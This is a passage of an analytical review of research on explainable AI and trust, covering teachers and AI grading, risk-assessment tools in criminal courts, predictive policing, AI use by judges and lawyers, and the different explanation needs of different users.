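Early research on teachers' trust in AI mostly concerned tools whose results teachers could check. In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) worked with school science teachers and an AI that graded students' answers. Teachers' concerns eased and their trust rose after the researchers explained how AI makes decisions compared with human experts, and how it could complement teachers. This is evidence that explanations can raise trust, but not that they make it better calibrated.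 Nazaretsky and colleagues also recommend letting teachers review, change and override an AI's recommendations before students see them, which supports the view that users need output they can check.

In a later study by an overlapping team, *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025), 41 chemistry teachers understood explanations based on the subject better than explanations based on data. Teachers who understood an explanation better also tended to trust the system more and accept its recommendations. One possible reason is that subject explanations are easier to check. A chemistry teacher can look through a student's answers for signs of confusion between mass and moles, but has little way to check a statement that the student resembles a cluster in the data.

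*Beyond Scores* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed seven maths and technology teachers in China about AI that judges which topics a student has mastered. All seven wanted to know the reasons for its results, and six would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgement. The interviewers had asked directly whether the teachers would want to know why, so the unanimous answer is weak evidence. But one teacher was specific, saying that a score would not be enough if the system reported that a student had poorly mastered a topic: "show me the evidence and how it arrived at that conclusion".

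Teachers can't observe mastery directly, but they can check the AI's judgement of it by looking at the answers behind it or setting another question. All seven teachers already considered how hard the questions were and whether the answers were correct, and six looked for typical patterns of error. Wei and colleagues then built a tool that shows the evidence behind each judgement and explains how different answers would have changed it. In a single-session trial, 21 trainee teachers became more accurate in judging students. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it suggests that explanations help when teachers can trace them to work they can inspect.

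Recent evidence on warnings that a student may fail is more limited. In a doctoral thesis, Kwakye (2025) studied how teachers, school leaders and students respond to predictions that come with explanations. Explanations tailored to the student made people more confident in their decisions and helped them plan support, but participants worried about overreliance, fairness and demographic profiling. The worry about profiling is reasonable, because a teacher can't change a family's low income, and a warning that cites it may lower her expectations of the child.

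*Towards transparent and trustworthy prediction of student learning* describes a more active role for the teacher. The researchers designed a prediction system with a course instructor. The system's explanations let the instructor use knowledge of the course and the students to help correct its predictions, though few schools could repeat this process for every course.

### What students want from a mark

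Students can more easily challenge an AI than most people affected by one, because they have their own work and often the marking criteria. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that students care about fast feedback, a clear rubric and a fair grade, and much less about the technology. The tool sometimes missed work because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page or the writing was too faint. The students complained, and the teacher restored the points. The teacher was surprised that students would challenge the AI long before a teacher.

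If this is common, labelling a mark as AI-generated could help get errors corrected. But it is one teacher's impression. A shy student may not complain about either kind of mark, and students are unlikely to report errors in their favour.

Students also want to know that somebody has read their work. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) quotes a teacher whose students all said no when asked whether AI could grade everything: "They want me to see their jokes and emotions." In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), which surveyed students about AI and human grading of their programming work, one student preferred teaching assistants "because they understand my effort and improvement". Some trusted both equally. Others preferred the AI because it was clearer or gave them a higher score, though a higher score is not a reason to trust a grader.

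Explaining how an AI grader works would not show a student that anyone had noticed their improvement. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) compared students who received an explanation of an AI grader with students who did not, and also asked for written comments. Some students were happy to use the grader for practice but wanted a person to verify marks that counted. They may have learned to expect this because staff on their course already checked another automatic grader's exam marks.

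The one student Farooq and colleagues interviewed would similarly accept wording from an AI if the feedback reflected the teacher's own reading and the marking criteria, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. Discovering that a teacher had used AI without disclosing it would give the student a reason to seek help from someone else. The teachers disagreed about disclosure. One would always tell students, while another expected that students, if told, would dismiss the feedback as AI-generated and unhelpful.

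Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a bare "AI-assisted" label with a short statement of what the teacher did, such as which rubric they used and which comments they rewrote. This would explain the teacher's part in the mark, which many students seem to want to know about. One teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* asked the AI for a paragraph "in teacher voice", and a student can't tell from such a paragraph whether the teacher read the essay. A record of the teacher's edits would be better evidence than tone, although a teacher who read carefully and agreed with everything would have no edits to show.

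### Whether teachers correct wrong marks

The best test of this view is an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

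When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. A regression estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

This is a serious problem for the view, because the grades were easy to check. The teachers had the standard in front of them and only needed to count the right answers. But the AI label accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even when the harsh grade had a colleague's name on it, teachers finished 1.4 points away from the fair grade, compared with an original error of 3 points. Some may have thought the five answers deserved different weights, but that would apply equally to both labels.

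Teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, yet they were less likely to correct its harsh grades. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, though schools might well have picked them to supervise AI marking.

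Defenders of checking can point out that the teachers were grading an invented student's work in a survey, and might have taken more care with their own students. The experiment also didn't test whether an explanation of the AI would have worked better. Evidence from medicine suggests it might not have, since clinicians in the melanoma study often gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, even though they had seen its explanation.

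### The time and knowledge that checking takes

The more time an AI saves a teacher on marking, the less likely it is that anyone has checked the marks. Suppose she has 60 essays and needs ten minutes to mark each one, or ten hours in all. If she checks the AI's marks properly by reading each essay, she might spend seven minutes on each and save three hours in total. If she reads only the AI's comments, she might spend one minute on each and save nine hours, but she couldn't tell whether the comments were true.

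The teachers who most need to save time may be the least able to check AI output. A government-school teacher in Punjab had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and described duties, such as polio campaigns and elections, that could take up a month of lesson time. The teacher expected that colleagues returning to such a backlog would not even consider whether using AI had a good or bad effect. Private-school teachers described more support, including planning software and training.

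Checking also requires knowledge of the subject. A teacher with 17 years' experience twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. Another warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass on the errors. Invented sources pose a similar problem for teachers and for lawyers checking citations. One of the American instructors noticed fictional sources in a student's project, but only someone who knows the field or looks the sources up will notice them.

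Students usually know less than their teachers, so they are less able to check an AI's answers. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, developed an exam-revision chatbot with lecturers at a vocational institute in Singapore. The lecturers reported fewer repeated questions and more confident students, but overall results did not improve significantly. Some students became dependent on the chatbot, and the gap between stronger and weaker students widened. The study doesn't show that unchecked answers caused these problems, but it suggests that teachers' satisfaction is a poor way to judge such a tool.

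### How schools could make checking easier

Someone other than the teacher can do part of the checking. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied a lesson-planning system used by 1,043 government-school teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka. AI drafted each plan from the textbook, one of 23 curators reviewed it, and the teacher then adapted it to the class. Teachers spent less time planning and reported less stress. The English plans were reliable, but those in Kannada, the local language, needed extensive corrections.

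This arrangement makes sense for lesson plans because many classes can use the same one. The teacher then relies on an expert curator to vouch for the plan, which is a source of extrinsic trust, and only needs to check whether it suits the class. Student essays can't be handled this way, because checking one essay doesn't spare other teachers from checking theirs.

For marking, designers can divide the output into smaller claims. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) describes a system that scores each criterion separately, using descriptions of the evidence to look for in the answer. A teacher who disagrees with a total of 6 out of 10 can then find the criterion responsible. Farooq and colleagues similarly propose showing each generated question next to the textbook passage it draws on. It is not yet clear how much this helps, since the Greek teachers already had a list of right and wrong answers.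 *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, is designed to find out more by comparing teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with the rubric and a short rationale. Some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong.

Even a careful teacher can't fully check an AI's mark when the marking criteria leave room for judgement. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which examines AI marking at three UK universities, cites research showing that experienced assessors in the same department apply the same criteria differently. So a teacher who would have given an essay 62 may reasonably accept an AI's 59.

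This tolerance could hide a bias. Suppose an AI gives 3 fewer marks to essays with traces of dialect than to equally good essays in standard English. A teacher who checked every essay against the rubric might approve all the marks, because each would look defensible by itself. Some of the American instructors were already worried that generative AI erases dialect differences. The university could find such a bias only by comparing the AI's marks across many students, or by examining how the model responds when only the dialect changes.

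## The view that explanation cannot earn trust in a system people reject: justice

A judge may believe that a sentence should depend on what the defendant did, not on what other people with similar records went on to do. Explaining how software predicts reoffending won't win her over. If she learns that being 20 years old added 5 points to the defendant's score, she will know more precisely what she objects to, but she will still doubt that a court should use such predictions at all.

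A defendant may object to the data instead. Suppose 1,000 people with convictions live in each of two districts, and 300 in each district commit another crime within three years. Police patrol the first district more heavily and catch 200 of the 300, but only 100 in the second. A model trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 20% in the first district and 10% in the second, although the true rate is 30% in both. An explanation that named the district as the main reason for a high score would be faithful to the model. The model would also score well when tested against arrest records, because they contain the same distortion.

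On this view, people can understand a system completely and still have good grounds to reject it. Jacovi and colleagues' account of intrinsic trust allows for this. In their account, intrinsic trust requires the model's reasoning to match the user's own idea of good reasoning, and a clear explanation can show the user that the two don't match.

Better data might satisfy the defendant, but the judge would still object however much the software improved. Her objection is strongest at sentencing, which usually involves just punishment and deterrence as well as prediction. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes bail cases in which the law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would flee or be rearrested. A judge in such a case has to make a prediction anyway, so she can hardly object to prediction as such.

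### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored a risk tool

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool that estimates whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. It adds up points for age, gender, earlier convictions and a few other facts, giving a total from 0 to 18 that the judge never sees. If the total is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise it shows "NA". The state hoped the reports would help judges find people who could serve a sentence outside prison.

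For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties, typically for about 50 minutes. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former staff of the sentencing commission, which built the tool. Two consultants from a group that campaigns for prisoners, one of them formerly incarcerated, helped her choose the questions.

Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The commission's figures showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss approached 86 judges. Some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so the 15 who agreed were probably better informed than most.

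The judges' most common reason was that the tool didn't help them. They already had habits about when to order a report, and none wanted to change them. Nearly half didn't find the reports themselves useful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Five called the tool "useless" or "worthless".

Many judges also knew little about it. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. Another didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Commission staff said the pandemic had derailed their plans to inform judges.

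Some judges worried that following the recommendation might keep a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence in jail longer, because a report can take 60 days or more. One judge refused to hold a defendant for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Many judges also objected to the tool on principle. About half feared that it ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". The formerly incarcerated consultant had raised the same concern before the interviews began. Other judges suspected racial bias, or thought that an experienced judge would do better without the tool. But the judges usually raised these concerns only after Pruss asked about them, and slightly more than half supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Pruss concludes that distrust can't explain why the judges ignored this tool.

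That conclusion depends partly on judges knowing their own motives. Nine volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, but didn't include themselves, and seven thought they sentenced better than their colleagues. A judge who dislikes any limit on her discretion may find it easier to call a tool useless than to admit that. Still, the complaint is believable, because two words on a form are of little use to anybody.

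The study is weak evidence that explanation fails, because the tool gave almost no explanation. More than half the judges wanted different information. Some wanted to know the risk category or how the commission had calculated it ("Show me the math"). Others wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, which a risk score can't show. One enthusiast for risk assessment preferred a much more detailed tool that the county's probation officers already used.

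The judges saw so little because the public had rejected earlier versions of the tool. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. In response, it removed the score and a chart comparing the defendant with other people. It also switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction after critics argued that arrests reflect racial profiling. These changes did not satisfy the critics, and they left the judges with nothing they could use. Rejection of the tool's purpose probably did contribute to its failure, although most of the people who rejected it were not its intended users.

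### Experiments on predictive policing

Predictive policing software estimates where crimes are likely to happen so that police can patrol there. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people judge such a system. Its first study involved 12 retired Dutch police officers, and its second 180 people recruited online who had never worked for the police.

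Each participant played an officer choosing where to send a patrol. They read notes from the officer's diary and from colleagues, chose a place on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. They did this eight times. One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both. The explanation included the AI's confidence, the contribution of factors such as past crime and weather, and a similar earlier case.

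The researchers measured appropriate trust in several ways, most simply by whether people followed the AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. In the larger study, the type of explanation had no significant effect on any of these measures or on how much people said they trusted the AI. The officers showed no major differences in appropriate trust either. Those who saw text and graphics together reported more trust (61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the rest), but the 12 officers were split into four groups of only about three each.

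In the larger study, participants who saw graphics, with or without text, did rate the explanations as more useful than participants who saw none. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who saw no explanation had nothing to rate. The analysis also treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The main result also needs caution, because Mehrotra and colleagues had decided in advance when the AI and the notes would be right.

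| Source of advice | Rounds in which it was right | Rounds in which it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI with good data on the area | 2 | 2 |
| AI with poor data on the area | 2 | 2 |
| Notes of an officer with long experience of the area | 4 | 0 |
| Notes of an officer with little experience of the area | 1 | 3 |

The AI was right half the time whether its data were good or poor, so even an explanation that perfectly conveyed the quality of the data could not have helped anyone decide when to follow the AI. A participant who followed the experienced officers' notes when they appeared, and the AI in the other rounds, would have been right 6 times out of 8. The retired officers averaged about 4 and the lay participants about 3. The experiment shows that people relied on the AI badly, but explanations might have revealed more about a system that was more reliable in some cases than in others.

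The participants' comments are more direct evidence of whether people reject the system's purpose. One retired officer, who had rated their initial trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, called AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong because you cannot train a system to do policing". Two others who began with little trust objected that AI lacks human intuition, or rarely captures what an offender is thinking. But the officers' average initial trust was 7.2, so most did not reject the system. The officer with the strongest objection was in the group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether one would have changed their mind.

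Lay participants were mostly positive about the AI. Some trusted it because the task was new to them, and others because it mentioned things they would not have considered, such as the weather. About 23% doubted its effectiveness, whatever type of explanation they saw. Some of them wanted information about current conditions or a way to validate its decisions. Twelve people said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they simply accepted the AI's answer. Confusing explanations probably led them to rely on the AI more than they should have.

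A better test of this view would recruit people who reject predictive policing and give only some of them an explanation. It would also include people who live in heavily patrolled districts. Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out the ethics of predictive policing and the people it affects, who may have the strongest reasons to reject it.

### What formerly incarcerated people asked for

People who have been in prison do not necessarily want less technology. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) sent ten open questions by post to men who had gone through parole, in which a board decides whether to release a prisoner under supervision. The 31 participants had spent at least 10 years in California prisons, and 22 were Hispanic. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in prison.

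Many of the men distrusted the board. They felt that commissioners expected Hispanic prisoners to sound uneducated and saw those who spoke well as manipulative. A prisoner who matched the stereotype risked seeming unreformed. The men also had little official guidance. One had learned about the process only from other prisoners, and some prisoners built profiles of individual commissioners, including their usual questions and "pet peeves".

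The men therefore wanted explanations of the board more than of software. They imagined tools that would explain what commissioners mean by terms such as "insight" into a crime, let prisoners practise for hearings, and translate the material for Spanish-speaking families. One suggested an AI that would sort a prisoner's achievements under the board's criteria. Another thought a commissioner who went against such an assessment would have to "clearly articulate why".

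They wanted the board to consider certificates and other evidence of what a prisoner had done since the conviction. Many risk tools rely on different facts. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) examines the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which San Francisco used to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its nine inputs include age at arrest, earlier convictions and missed court dates, which study and good conduct cannot change. Parole tools may also consider housing and neighbourhood. Savage and colleagues warn that such a tool could rate a stable, supportive home as high risk just because it is in a poor area.

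Faddoul and colleagues also asked two previously convicted people which information would best predict whether a defendant would return to court or reoffend. The two suggested their own ideas before sorting cards showing facts that existing tools use. Two people can't represent all defendants, but asking for their ideas first is a good method because it doesn't limit them to the data courts already collect.

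The parole survey counts against the idea that people who distrust the justice system will reject any AI within it. But the questions invited the men to imagine helpful technology, and all of them had eventually left prison, so people the board kept refusing might be less hopeful. The men also described tools to help prisoners and their families. They might feel differently about a score the board used to judge them, which would fit the view that a system's purpose matters more than how well anyone explains it.

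### The argument from due process

The main argument for still explaining scores in court comes from due process, the principle that the state must treat people fairly and let them answer the case against them. A defendant who doesn't know the basis of a score can't show that it is wrong. In San Francisco, court staff entered the nine facts by hand, so a defendant's score could be based on an error, like that of a loan applicant whose record includes somebody else's missed payments.

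Knowing how the tool combines the facts also helps defence lawyers. A defendant arrested the day before their 23rd birthday gets 2 more points for the risk of a new crime than one arrested a few days later. The first defendant's lawyer can argue that the extra points mean very little in this case, but only if the lawyer knows how age affects the score.

The foundation that developed the PSA published the inputs and their weights, but not the data or the statistical model behind them. Faddoul and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to challenge a decision based on the tool. A lawyer can check the addition but can't tell whether the weights suit defendants in San Francisco. The scores also came without an error rate. If one released defendant missed court and another appeared, the tool would score the first higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who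 knew that figure might rely less on a high score.

The due process argument doesn't require the defendant to trust the tool. The less a defendant trusts it, the more they need an explanation, because they are more likely to want to contest the result. The same is true of a loan applicant with a legal right to reasons, though a defendant may lose their liberty. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that explanation can't earn trust in a system people reject, since courts would owe people explanations even if these never made anyone more trusting.

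A defendant can use an explanation of their own case to correct an entry or question a weight, but will rarely persuade a judge at a bail hearing that courts should not use group statistics at all. Opponents of a tool's purpose usually have to persuade a legislature or a commission, and they need information for that too. The Pennsylvania commission developed its tool in public and invited comment on each version, so critics knew that it predicted rearrests and were able to object.

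### How little risk tools have changed rulings

A deputy public defender told Faddoul and colleagues that San Francisco judges followed the PSA's "do not release" recommendations in over 90% of cases. This figure doesn't show how much the tool influences judges, because the tool automatically recommends against release for some charges, such as murder, and judges would probably have detained most of those defendants anyway. Measuring its influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool.

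Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such comparisons that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The best evidence is the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend, in either direction, did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool.

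Weaker studies are slightly more encouraging. An analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. If half of all defendants had gone to jail without a tool, about 39% would have gone with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and other reforms may have begun at the same time as the tools. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on such tools.

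A small average effect can hide unfairness. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Explaining the tool would not have prevented this, because the disparity came from how judges chose when to follow it.

Ignoring a good prediction can also do harm. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Simulations suggested that following the study's algorithm could have reduced crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. This evidence matters for judges who reject prediction on principle, particularly at bail, where predicting is part of the job. But the algorithm was more sophisticated than most tools in use, and another study found that judges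 deciding alone made fewer errors than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations.

### Public views of AI as a judge

Higher accuracy may not persuade people who disagree about what a judge is for. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of students. According to the paper, whether this made it a better judge depends on old disputes about the nature of law. Someone who thinks a good judge sometimes departs from precedent might count the model's accuracy against it.

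Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about a fictional dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides get legal advice from AI, and another AI then mediates in court without a human judge. Respondents most often named AI errors as a risk of the mediation, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy. Some rejected AI judging outright. Kieslich and colleagues note that technical improvements can't remove many of these concerns.

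Yet outright rejection does not seem to have been the majority view. The average answer to whether the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly towards yes. Many people saw the case as simple and thought AI could save time and money, and they might well have answered differently about a prison sentence. People who believed that AI is generally fair were more accepting, but those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were no more accepting than others. This only weakly supports the view that fairness matters more than understanding, since people are poor judges of their own knowledge and the survey explained no particular system.

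AI may also reduce trust in human judges who use it. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which people put more trust in judges who relied only on their own expertise than in judges who had help from AI. If so, a court that adopts AI must justify it to the public as well as to its judges.

### AI for legal research and drafting

Many judges accept AI for work that leaves the decision to them. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%).

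Of the judges who replied, 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. If they were typical, the figure for all federal judges would be between about 30% and 48%. But judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeal court judges did, so little can be concluded about them.

The judges used AI built into legal research platforms more than general chatbots. Jaitley and colleagues think this may be because judges know the suppliers and consider their products more reliable. Judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the courts, and their worries included cases invented by AI and the loss of legal skills. About 45% said court administrators had offered them no training. The survey was about what judges use, so it is only indirect evidence of what they need explained.

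Few recent studies seem to have interviewed judges or lawyers about this kind of work, and judges' public remarks only partly fill the gap. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI for drafting jury instructions and case histories. One, Anthony Porcelli, used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. A judge in that situation needs to know quickly whether a cited case exists and supports the point, which is much more useful than an account of how the model found it.

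Unchecked AI output has already caused trouble in court. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that courts have punished several lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented, and that two judges admitted their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) mentions a database of more than 2,200 incidents involving AI hallucinations. Earlier studies it cites found that general language models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but even one invented case can mislead a court.

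New York responded with a model rule that its judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. It requires anyone who uses AI for a court filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and make sure the filing contains no fabricated cases. This includes people who represent themselves, who may not have access to a good legal database.

Some errors are much easier to check for than others.

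| Error in an AI draft | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Look it up in a legal database |
| Wrong quotation | Compare it with the original |
| Real case, misstated ruling | Read the judgment |
| Missing case or fact that matters | Do the research again |

The first three checks need only the draft and its sources, just as a teacher can check a quiz against the textbook. The last check requires looking beyond those sources. Suppose a draft cites eight real cases and describes them correctly, but leaves out a recent appeal court ruling that the trial judge must follow. A lawyer could read all eight judgments without discovering the omission. Williams reports that a New York judge sees the neglect of binding appeal court decisions as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

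Lawyers could decide how much research to repeat if they knew how often a tool misses important cases in a particular kind of work. Williams argues that this evidence hardly exists. Studies have measured how often some tools make errors, but not how serious the errors are or how likely a lawyer is to catch them. New York's court administration approves tools for its own judges and staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. At least one judge has resorted to running reliability experiments while deciding a case. Williams would rather have independent experts test the tools, because trial judges and legal aid offices lack the time and methods to do it well.

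## Whether one explanation can serve different users

A judge may want to know what a risk score consists of, while the defendant wants to know whether the facts behind it are right, and the court's administrators want to know whether the tool is fit for use. A single explanation for all of them would take less work to write and be easier to check. It would also avoid some confusion. If a bank tells its loan officer that missed payments sank an application, and tells the applicant that a higher income would have been enough, both statements may be true, but the officer and the applicant will seem to disagree when they discuss the decision.

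Some researchers look for explanation needs that people share across sectors. Others think these needs depend too much on a person's role, expertise and task for this approach to work. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) argues that every explanation is for someone and about something, and that designers have to start from both.

### Needs that people share across sectors

For *A Cross-Sector Framework For Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Through Co-Creation*, Khan, Wolff and Islam (2025) held a workshop with people from logistics, healthcare, education, construction, agriculture and manufacturing. Participants across sectors wanted transparency, accuracy in context, personalisation and control over explanations. Preferences also differed by sector, so the framework combines shared principles with room for adaptation.

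This is weaker support for a universal explanation than it seems. People who ask for personalisation and accuracy in context are asking for explanations to vary, so they can agree on both and still need different explanations. The workshop also left out banking and justice. People who receive explanations in those fields often want to challenge a decision, whereas a farmer who uses a forecast to choose a harvest date usually makes a choice that nobody else has a right to appeal.

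For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. People in different jobs often asked for the same thing, although the researchers had expected different groups to need different explanations. Legal staff, procurement staff and policymakers, for example, all wanted to know a system's biases, assumptions and limits. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, so a job title was a poor guide to what somebody wanted.

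Only about half of the participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. They spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs. A lawyer has to explain a system to clients and a trainer to trainees, much as a loan officer has to explain a refusal to a customer. These shared needs seem to come from shared tasks, which can occur in any sector.

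### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as the answer to a question. They listed the questions that existing explanation methods can answer, added some about the system's data, output and performance, and sorted the resulting question bank into nine kinds. The table applies the question bank to the invented loan applicant who earns £26,000, has missed 3 payments and scores 28 against a pass mark of 40.

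| Kind of question | What an answer might be |
|---|---|
| Input: what data did the system learn from? | Past loans, including how many and from which customers |
| Output: what does the result mean? | A score, which the bank uses to approve or refuse |
| Performance: how accurate is it? | The share of approved applicants who repaid |
| How does it work overall? | Each £1,000 of income adds 0.5 points and each missed payment takes off 10 |
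| Why this result? | Compared with the average applicant, missed payments cost 20 points and income 2 |
| Why not approval? | An applicant with the same income but 1 missed payment would have passed |
| What if the income were £40,000? | The score would be 35, still a refusal |
| How to get a different result? | An income of £50,000, or 1 missed payment |
| What could change without changing the result? | With 3 missed payments, any income below £50,000 leads to a refusal |

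A SHAP chart for this applicant mainly answers the "why" question, so someone who wanted to know any of the other eight things could find it useless even if it were faithful and clear.

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM to find out which questions matter in practice. Each described what the users of one AI product wanted to know, then went through cards showing the questions and, if there was time, ranked them. "Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked near the top. Users tended to ask them after something surprised them. A designer of a clothing sales tool complained that LIME would identify a boot cut as the reason for poor sales but not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

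Performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. This is weak evidence against the view that proof of accuracy matters more than explanation. But the designers doubted the performance figures themselves, which lay users find hard to interpret and which may not reflect how well a system works in practice. Users did want to know whether a system was good enough for a particular purpose. Doctors, for instance, would tolerate many false alarms from a system that rarely missed a tumour.

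Counterfactual questions did not rank high either, and the designers mentioned only three that users had asked. Few products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, so users may not have known to ask for them.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the original categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 suggested additions to the categories, such as how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other users. The designers also thought that people ask about the data and the system's limits when they are new, but mostly about unexpected results once they use the system regularly. If so, even a single nurse or loan officer will need different explanations over time.

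The researchers collected all these questions second-hand, from designers at one company who mostly worked on tools for professionals. People affected by a decision might well ask different questions.

### What affected people ask

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI and let them ask the questions. Half considered an Austrian system for predicting a job-seeker's chances of finding work, which its developers finished but the employment agency never put into use. The others considered a wristband that detects older people's falls and monitors their sleep and movement. The participants included job-seekers and retired people, as well as job counsellors, care workers and a doctor who might use such systems.

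Each participant had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything about the system and got spoken answers. For another 15 minutes they could also consult a shortened version of the question bank. Then they voted on whether to adopt the system.

Many of their questions had nothing to do with how a model reaches a result. Eighteen were about why anyone wanted to introduce the system. Twenty-eight were about how it would fit into the organisation, including who would see the data and how to correct a mistake. Fourteen, nearly all about the employment system, were about how it would affect relationships, such as whether a counsellor would still listen to the job-seeker. Four asked who was responsible for introducing it. Neither a feature attribution nor a counterfactual can answer the job-seeker who wanted to see their own results and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?"

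The largest group, 187 questions, concerned the system's technical details, such as its inputs, errors and limits. But participants asked many of these only after seeing the question bank, which may have influenced what they asked. It also helped them by raising subjects they had not considered.

The two systems prompted different questions. The employment system drew 28 of the 31 questions about which facts a system considers, while the wristband drew 30 of the 31 about everyday operation, including whether one could shower with it. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it. On the employment system, five voted for, six voted against and one abstained. Schmude and colleagues found that people who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Knowing that a system affects someone is therefore not enough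 to determine what that person needs to know.

Participants were voting on a policy, which probably encouraged questions about purpose. Only six questions in the study were about how the system would handle a particular case, but someone who had just been refused a training course by the employment agency would presumably ask "why me?" first. The catalogue is good evidence that affected people need more than reasons for a result, but it is not good evidence that they need those reasons less.

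### Lawyers and a refused loan

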